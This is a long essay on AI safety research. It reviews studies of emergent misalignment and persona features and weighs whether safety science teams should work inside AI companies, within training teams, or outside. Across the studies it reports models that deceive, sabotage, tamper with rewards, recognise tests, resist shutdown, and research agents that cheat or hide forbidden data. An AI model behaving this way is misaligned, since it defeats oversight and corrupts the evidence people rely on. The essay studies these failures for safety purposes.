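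The feature could also give an early warning. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers didn't appear until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

### What the explanation leaves out

Wang and colleagues identified directions that control the behaviour but did not trace how the model gets from a question to the persona, or from the persona to a particular answer. They think this may require work on circuits. The persona account is also too simple to explain the variety they observed. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of behaviour.

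Their steering was also crude. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares it to a "blunt instrument" and reports that it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

The first analysis looked only at features that had become more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined those that had become less active. The one that fell most was normally active at the start of every assistant reply, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Several of these features could realign a misaligned model but did little to misalign the original one. Bad training data therefore seems both to strengthen a bad character and to weaken the usual helpful one.

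It was also an easier problem than a science team will usually face. The researchers knew in advance what bad behaviour they were looking for, had questions that brought it out, and were comparing two models separated by only a short period of training. When they tried to do without the questions and used only the training data, they found the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features among the 100 that had risen most, but someone would still have had to recognise that these mattered. Even so, sparse autoencoders, which had disappointed Google DeepMind's researchers, got them further here than simpler methods did.

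### What later studies found

Good evidence now suggests that the persona exists before the bad training starts. Nadaf had a 14-billion-weight model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious, and identified a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones made no difference. Adding them to the model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing the directions during training is a stronger test than steering a finished model, because it shows that misalignment did not develop when the persona was unavailable. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked more than the persona.

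In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. It is less clear whether misaligned models all work the same way inside. Earlier research had found similar directions in separately trained models, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that this does not show whether the same components produce the effect.

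Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It appeared late in training, and in five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They conclude that the effect is an avoidable result of training for too long.

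Yet Vetter and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in all four of their models, all with 27 billion weights or fewer, at rates between 17% and 35%. The training data probably explains much of the difference, since Vetter's group used bad medical, legal and security advice while Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used code. The two groups also used different tests. Nadaf's results support the idea that insecure code is a weak trigger in smaller models. The 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, less often than after training on the security-course version (4.5% to 8%). Betley's group saw the reverse in GPT-4o.

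Fine-tuning on human writing seems much less likely to cause misalignment than fine-tuning on text written by models. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. OpenAI's team had similarly found that human-written errors produced almost no misalignment once the team excluded incoherent models. The persona account does not explain why the form of the text should matter so much.

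Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) challenge the retraining result most directly in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-weight model alternately on bad and good financial advice, and at first 40 good examples seemed to correct its behaviour. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They worked mainly with one model and one dataset, so their result does not refute what OpenAI found in GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of equal length.

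Measurement is a problem for the whole field. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and the usual test does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. It also reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that a leading version of the persona theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

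Companies do not deliberately train their products on bad advice, but models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks. OpenAI's researchers found that models trained to cheat on coding tests scored zero on the main misalignment test but were more deceptive in other situations. Anthropic later found that cheating in real programming environments could lead to deception and sabotage, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

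In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. In simulations it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but it behaved well when nothing was obviously grading it. It acted more like a character who will do anything for a high score than like a cartoon villain, so the toxic persona is probably only one of several ways the effects of narrow training can spread.

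### How large these experiments are

These experiments are tiny next to the training of a frontier model, even when the model itself is large. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples in 43 steps. DeepSeek reports pretraining V3, the model from which V3.1 derives, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if each fine-tuning example had 1,000 tokens, pretraining would have used about 2.7 million times as much text.

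OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o's training run, so its study can't be compared with that run exactly. Each fine-tuned copy saw 6,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 94 steps. The sparse autoencoder needed far more data. OpenAI trained it on activations from 136 billion tokens, nearly 1% of DeepSeek's total. Collecting activations takes much less computation per token than training a model, because the weights stay fixed and the text passes through only half of the layers. But the autoencoder is itself a large network, since each of its two weight tables has 2.1 million entries, one per feature, for every dimension of the activation. OpenAI used the same autoencoder for all the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, so it didn't have to train one for each.

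## The case for a separate science team inside the company

Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment from outside OpenAI but, unlike OpenAI's researchers, couldn't look inside GPT-4o to explain it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives such access as a major reason the company exists.

Anthropic offered four arguments for studying the largest models. The problems it worries about most might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. Researchers also need to see how safety methods and risks change as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

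A footnote adds that customer access is not enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require a company to develop models itself. This is no longer true of fine-tuning, since Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o as outsiders, but it is still true of interpretability for any model whose weights are secret.

These arguments favor an institution that has frontier models and prioritizes safety, but they do not show that the researchers need their own team. People who defend separate teams also rely on other claims. The whole case is roughly as follows.

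Reasons to work inside the company:

- Some important behaviours appear only, or first, in the strongest models.
- Insiders can study those models before release and see how the company trained them.
- The people who build and release models act more readily on advice from colleagues they know.

Reasons to keep the team separate:

- A team with its own goals can work on a problem before it holds up a release.
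- Someone who did not build a model is more likely to find its faults.

Most of the people quoted below in support of this case work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their claims about their own freedom and influence deserve some caution.

### Behaviours that appear first in strong models

Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example, described by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed this awareness by steering, which here meant subtracting a direction from the model's internal activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. That direction may also have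 contained some concept of misbehaviour, which could itself explain the increase, but DeepMind's team doubts this.

Researchers had predicted such behaviour for years, but before 2025 they had seen little more than models remarking in passing that they were probably being tested. This supports Anthropic's claim that some problems arise only in strong models. But the case for inside access also requires that researchers cannot reproduce the behaviour well enough in a weaker model.

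Anthropic preferred to study some of the worst behaviours in small models. It proposed deliberately training traits such as deception into models too small to do much harm, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

DeepMind's team welcomes methods that give open-weight models a form of test awareness, because researchers can then study the behaviour early and know what caused it. But it holds projects on artificial examples like these to a higher standard, because the examples might have quirks that don't carry over to frontier models.

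The best evidence would come from comparing small models made to reproduce a behaviour with frontier models that developed it naturally. If explanations from the small models usually also applied to the frontier models, the argument for inside access would be much weaker. Studies of emergent misalignment are mixed on this point, since researchers disagree about how reliably smaller models show the effect at all.

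Even when a behaviour appears first in the most advanced models, outsiders will see it once comparable models become public. So part of an inside team's advantage is a head start, which matters most if a model could do serious harm in the meantime.

### What insiders can see

Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, wrote that he used to think his team should work on whatever seemed most important. He had come to prefer projects that Google would eventually want to build into its models, or that needed something outsiders lacked, such as a lot of computing power, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge of current research. When team members wanted to do other important work, he was more likely to suggest that they collaborate with outsiders or mentor them. Over the previous year, about ten team members had supervised some 50 external researchers,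 who produced around 25 papers under this supervision.

Access to training records is a less obvious advantage. DeepMind's interpretability team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model showed some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration. In one transcript, the model wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". The team also thinks that Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic succeeded partly because it saw such records and was among the first to look inside each new model. With that access, researchers may find something new in almost any line of enquiry.

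But access matters less for some questions. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. White-box methods were resource-intensive on such a large model, so DeepMind's researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions were causing the behaviour. When they told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

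Palisade, an outside research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. DeepMind's team could not investigate properly because the models are closed. A science team has inside access only to its own company's models.

The argument also assumes that only employees can have this access. The outside assessments that OpenAI has agreed to host on its premises will test that assumption. If outside assessors can study unreleased models, activations and training data for as long as they need, there will be much less reason to employ researchers for this work. The argument will be stronger if the assessors get only short visits or see only nearly finished models.

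### Advice from colleagues

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had once imagined large companies as efficient markets. He assumed that someone would already be working on any safety measure worth having. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because managers are busy and nobody has the job of looking across the company for useful things it has neglected. Many measures that no one opposes will happen very late, or never, unless a safety team pushes for them.

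According to Nanda, such a team has to show that a technique solves a problem the company cares about before it goes into a product. The technique must also leave the model's performance intact, take little compute to run, and be easy to add to existing code. A monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime, for example, is useless if it also blocks many harmless requests, and academic papers often don't check for this. Researchers inside the company know which evaluations their colleagues rely on, including unpublished ones. They can also write the code themselves and ask the product team to accept it, which is a much smaller request than asking busy engineers to build it.

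Trust also depends on not exaggerating. Nanda wants his colleagues to call out scaremongering so that people listen when they raise a real concern. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level".

Beth Barnes, who founded the outside evaluator METR, is more sceptical. As Wiblin described her view to Nanda, researchers who join a company hoping to influence its decisions spend most of their time on research and may not be good at persuading people inside it. Nanda saw some truth in this. He said that at DeepMind a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation, and most of the team gives them evidence and working code.

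This makes the advantage more fragile than it seems. A science team could lose most of its influence when two or three people leave, and the heads of OpenAI's safety teams have left often.

Outsiders can also influence a company. Shah said the most useful external research for DeepMind had probably been the work of Redwood Research, a non-profit, on controlling models that might be working against their developers. He particularly valued its distinction between trusted and untrusted models. Still, people inside DeepMind had to recognise the value of these ideas and apply them. This suggests that a company needs some insiders who understand the research, but not that they have to do all of it. The case for an inside team would be stronger if records showed that the company had changed or delayed releases on the team's advice but not on similar advice from outside.

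### Time away from the release schedule

When a fault threatens to delay a launch, engineers usually choose a method they already trust. According to Nanda, the standard fix is to add fine-tuning data that demonstrates the right behaviour. This often works, but he doubts it would work for deception, because a model might only learn to hide it. He wants other tools to be ready by the time they are needed, and told 80,000 Hours that his team is free to start on a problem it expects to become serious in six or 12 months.

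The last step, about hiding, should be treated with caution because Nanda did not explain why the data would fail. More generally, a problem can take longer to solve than a release schedule allows. Nanda likes company safety frameworks partly because they create what he calls "managed crises". For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, people at Google became keen to develop protections before the danger was real.

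A separate team can also pursue questions that have no obvious use. One project under Lindsey began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers explored this for a month or two without a definite goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. The work on Sonnet 4.5 also started from curiosity about what the model would do if it believed it was in real use. A team with a launch date would find it hard to justify starting either project.

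All of this assumes that the company leaves the team alone. OpenAI closed Superalignment long before its research plan was due to end. Shah accepted that "constant pressures and distractions from more immediately pressing things" affect DeepMind to some degree. Still, his team members mostly choose their own projects if they persuade him of the value and find enough collaborators.

The case for a separate team also assumes that the company lacks open-ended research. By December 2025, Shah was telling Wiblin that his team knew what it needed to do and that the hard part was doing it. A model like Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage several of the others. He increasingly needed people who would carry out the obvious measure rather than look for the ideal one and write a paper about it.

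Shah runs the kind of team this argument defends, so his experience is probably the best evidence against separating such a team too much. A defender could reply that today's obvious measures came from earlier research, and a team that only implements such measures will eventually run out of them. Even DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who report a lot of autonomy, try to learn within about two weeks whether an idea is working. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries.

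### A reviewer who did not build the model

Anthropic divided its safety research into "alignment capabilities", which develops ways to train better-behaved models, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work and will keep working in stronger models. It compared them to the blue and red teams in a security exercise, where the blue team defends a system and the red team attacks it.

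The harder alignment turns out to be, the more a company will rely on people who look for holes in its training methods. If alignment is easy, those methods may provide most of the benefit. If it is nearly impossible, Anthropic wrote, alignment science will have to supply a very strong case for halting the development of advanced AI. A team whose job is to finish the next model has little reason to make that case.

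A separate team's habits may matter as much as its incentives. DeepMind's interpretability team thinks people who train frontier models rarely ask what is happening inside them, and that its own field attracts more researchers who like to form several hypotheses and try to disprove them. When Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on misalignment, the result looked like success, and it took a suspicious reader to ask why the score had fallen so far.

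But a separate team is independent only of the training team. Its members still work for the same company as the people whose work they review, and often own shares in it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, acknowledged that salary, shares and the opinions of colleagues could all distort his views. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing specifically about his work there. That exception would cover most of what a science team has to report. Separation would look more valuable if such teams regularly published results that embarrassed their own companies.

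### Building the models in order to study them

If safety research requires the strongest models, people worried about those models have a reason to build them. Doing so adds a competitor and may bring the danger closer. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. It said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, waiting to offer it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

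Andy Matuschak, a researcher who writes about software and learning, found the essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up, and that a company that expected to resist it should explain how. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024) also treats acceleration as a very powerful argument against most jobs at these companies, but makes an exception for some safety roles.

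The usual reply is that others would build the models anyway. An online commenter, kouteiheika, quotes a later statement of Anthropic's view that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Carlsmith similarly imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

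In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, says a competitive company can do three things that others can't. It can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on rivals by attracting staff and customers who care about responsibility, and tell the world how widely used models behave. A few years earlier, he doubted that any company could do this and stay competitive. He believes Anthropic has managed it, but warns that this may not last.

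The reply is weaker than it sounds, because a new company with excellent researchers adds to the race instead of simply replacing a competitor. 80,000 Hours makes this point about individuals who say that someone else would do their job anyway. Their employer presumably chose them because they were better than the next candidate, and skilled people are scarce, so hiring them increases the total amount of work done. On the other hand, delaying powerful AI while computing power keeps accumulating could speed up the last stage of development, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous.

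The objection applies fully to Anthropic, whose founders wanted frontier models partly in order to study them. It is much weaker against a science team at Google, which would build Gemini anyway. Such a team has to worry about whether its findings speed up development or make the company look safer than it is, but it does not have to justify the models' existence. Someone could therefore support science teams at every existing frontier company and still think it was a mistake to found another such company.

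## The case for putting the effort into training instead

Some people agree that companies should study their models but think a separate science team is the wrong way to do it. One argument is that companies should merge science teams into training teams, so that the people who find a fault work beside the people who can fix it. The other is that explaining today's models is a poor use of talented people and computing power, because scaling up training will soon produce stronger models that do that work better. A company could accept either argument without the other. OpenAI made versions of both in 2026.

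### Merging the work into the training teams

When OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, Chen told Wired it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development", Engadget reported. He had made a similar point about research in general, telling the Financial Times that combining it with real-world deployment speeds up feedback and makes the science more rigorous, according to Dataconomy. He was defending OpenAI's commitment to long-term research after the company had wound down several projects outside language models.

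The argument is mostly about delay. A separate team that finds a fault has to write it up, persuade the training team that it matters, and wait for a run in which someone can correct it. A researcher on the training team can change the data directly. The correction itself may need little data. In the work on emergent misalignment, about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of one model's malicious answers. If many fixes are like that, the slow part is getting someone to apply them.

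Advice can also come too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a review just before release would have come after the damage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Collecting such evidence is hard without people who work closely with the training run.

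A company can also ignore advice. Leike resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team and complained that the company had put products before safety, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Supporters of merging can reasonably argue that the team had no power over what OpenAI released because it was separate. But a company that ignores a separate team may also ignore the same people inside a training team, where fewer outsiders would notice.

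The standard objection is that builders would then grade their own work. A training team with a deadline has an obvious reason to read an ambiguous result favourably. Even without that bias, once people train a model to do well on a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct faults such as deception, and scored each method on three to five public tests. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise. The researchers also kept back a test that the agents never saw. A merged team needs someone to do the same, preferably someone who is not trying to raise the score.

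The other half of the objection, which Constantin raised in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), is that separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity could each find their own area acceptable without anyone asking how the risks combine.

People who favour merging can answer that a separate team still belongs to the same company, so it was never very independent. They can also ask for written evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the organised arguments about risk that some other dangerous industries use. Anyone qualified can check such a document, whoever wrote it, though OpenAI admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

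Jain and the Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every year, take the overall view at OpenAI. The assessors OpenAI admitted in November are a further check, and it has set rules for them on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Except for the point about independence, these replies rely on bringing back people who did not build the model, so they concede part of the objection. The case for merging looks strongest for known faults with known remedies, which Shah says now make up most of the work at Google DeepMind. It is less convincing for faults nobody has thought to look for, because a full release schedule leaves little time to look. OpenAI's history also suggests that reporting lines matter less than both sides assume. According to Stan, the company had already put safety under a research lead once in the previous two years, and in 2026 Chen still found safety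 work hard to coordinate.

### The bet on scale

The argument from scale goes back to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw a pattern repeat across 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Later, someone got much further with a general method that could use more computing power. In chess, many researchers had tried to encode what good players know, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

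Sutton was writing about how to build AI, so applying his lesson to science teams extends his argument. If minds are too complex for simple accounts, a team that tries to write down how a language model works may be repeating the chess programmers' mistake.

Sutton's essay seems a better argument for studying models with learning and computing power than for not studying them, because the newer tools for studying models are already built the way he recommends. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder learned its features in training instead of having a person choose them, and the tool that turns activations into English learned its descriptions in a similar way.

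A more practical version of the argument is that what researchers learn from a small or old model may be false of the next large one. Some evidence supports this. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o behave maliciously but barely affected a model with 14 billion weights, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests that had worked on its predecessors. A larger model can acquire an ability that changes how it responds to the same experiment, so researchers can't always predict its behaviour by extending a trend from smaller models.

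Small experiments sometimes mislead training teams too, but those teams keep running them. OpenAI describes its researchers designing an improvement, testing it at scale and only then adding it to a main training run. A science team could work the same way if it had enough computing power to repeat its important experiments on larger models, so the disagreement is partly about how to divide computing power between teams.

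### How much research agents can do

People who put scale first also expect strong models to take over the study of models. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wrote in September 2026 that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". By that September, it had met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

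The company's November figures show fast progress from a low base. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed the research tasks handed to them without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

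Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the gain may come from choosing suitable tasks. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed three-quarters of complex tasks in writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But in interviews, the researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, high-level planning was still a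 minimal share of what agents wrote.

Measurements at Anthropic support the same conclusion. By the company's own index, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

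### Agents as alignment researchers

Most of that work is ordinary AI development, but two experiments in 2026 tested agents on alignment itself. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI more intelligent than they are. The measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

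PGR = (strong model after teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 and the strong model, which could reach 80, scores 75 after teaching, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had worked with models of four billion weights or fewer and had probably exploited peculiarities of those models. This is the problem that critics of small-scale research have in mind, and automating the research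 did not remove it.

In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, one at a time, in small open-weight models. For each test, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the researchers rejected any that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

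The best methods also worked on the hidden tests for all ten faults and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the original models had at most seven billion weights, so even the larger ones were far smaller than frontier models. In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 helped train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model came close to the released model's alignment scores with only about 2,400 training examples, though the researchers measured only the ten faults they had set out to correct.

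For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people proposed methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

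The agents also cheated. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In August, the researchers caught cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden data. The researchers excluded these runs but may have missed others.

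### What is left for people to do

In both experiments, people had already done an important part of the science by deciding what to measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. Agents are well suited to running experiments, but designing the measures is often the hardest part. This distinction may explain an apparent conflict with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which reports that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. The agents in that study were creating new benchmarks, whereas those of Chen and colleagues were improving scores on benchmarks that people had picked.

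Schulman, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects judging how a model should behave to be the last part of the work that people give up. In a discussion that 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, he said post-training teams need so many staff because people have to make that judgment in countless situations. He held this view even though he also thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer within three or four years.

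Neither experiment required agents to explain a behaviour, the way OpenAI's researchers had tried to explain emergent misalignment. An agent can raise a score thousands of times without anyone learning why the model was deceptive. A higher score may be enough for a training team, but raising scores is a poor substitute for interpretability if the aim is to find faults that no test yet covers.

The other remaining task is checking the agents' results, and it could become very large. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model was safe even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. No experiment directly shows that an advanced model is aligned, so researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these prove. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors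 of judgement, so a hundred studies that agree might be little stronger evidence than one. Such errors would also be harder to spot in a safety case built on thousands of the agents' studies.

Even in mathematics, where an argument is either valid or not, checking takes effort. OpenAI released a set of AI-written results in October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14, according to The Rundown AI. Alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker, and agents cannot yet do all the checking themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test of whether agents can find where another agent cheated, and current agents did not do this well enough.

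So far, automation has changed the work of a science team more than it has removed the need for one. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. This could require far fewer people per experiment, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But it also strengthens the case for some separation between teams. If a training team can generate 150 candidate fixes for each fault, the people who keep the hidden tests and look for cheating should probably not be the ones under deadline pressure to find a fix.

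The timing of the bet on scale is harder to defend, because a company has to build the stronger models before they can help and must already be able to tell whether to trust them. OpenAI wrote in September that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

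## The case for doing the work outside the companies

A science team belongs to the company whose models it studies, whether it works separately or as part of a training team. Some critics think employees should not be the main judges of their employer's models. Others think careful people do harm by working at these companies at all, because their presence makes a company look safer than it is.

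The two complaints have different remedies. Someone who mainly wants independence could accept a science team inside the company if strong outside reviewers checked its conclusions. Someone who objects to the cover such a team gives the company would want the team's members to leave.

### Why employees make poor judges

Assessing a model's dangers takes a lot of judgement. Someone has to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, set the score that counts as dangerous and pick the results to publish. Employees make these choices while their pay, shares and friendships depend on the company. Readers cannot correct for any bias, because the company keeps much of the evidence secret. The final judgement should therefore come from people who gain nothing from a reassuring answer.

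Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outside reviewer can also judge a company's evidence separately from its conclusion. METR (2026), for example, agreed with one of Anthropic's low estimates of risk but found the company's evidence inadequate.

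This argument is about who judges a model, which is a narrower question than who studies it. The need for outside judges doesn't make a company's own research teams unnecessary, just as a large company that needs an outside auditor still needs its own accountants.

Giving up a company salary also removes only one source of bias. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor, so a salary from an AI company can't have been the main reason.

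### Who else could do the work

University researchers can publish what they like and spend years on a question with no commercial use. They mostly study open-weight models, which are enough for a lot of research, including much of the later work on emergent misalignment. The largest of these models are expensive to run. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for a shared service that lets academics inspect the activations of large open models remotely, though it does not give them the weights of Claude or GPT.

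Non-profit evaluators such as METR can compare companies that would not show each other their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared models and information about how they used AI agents internally. METR assessed whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for each new release.

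Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't need a company's money. In 2024 the British institute, AISI, and its American counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But AISI relies on voluntary agreements and has no power to stop a launch. Although it is independent of the companies, it is still exposed to politics, since the government that funds it also wants AI investment.

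None of these bodies can verify something that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Independence would make an evaluator's opinion more honest, but it would not provide a way to test that opinion.

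Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. She also warned that testing a model alone can mislead, because the software around it may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

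### Models, money and staff

Money for outside work has become easier to find. The governments of Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. That could buy a lot of computing power, but most outside groups have nowhere near as much money.

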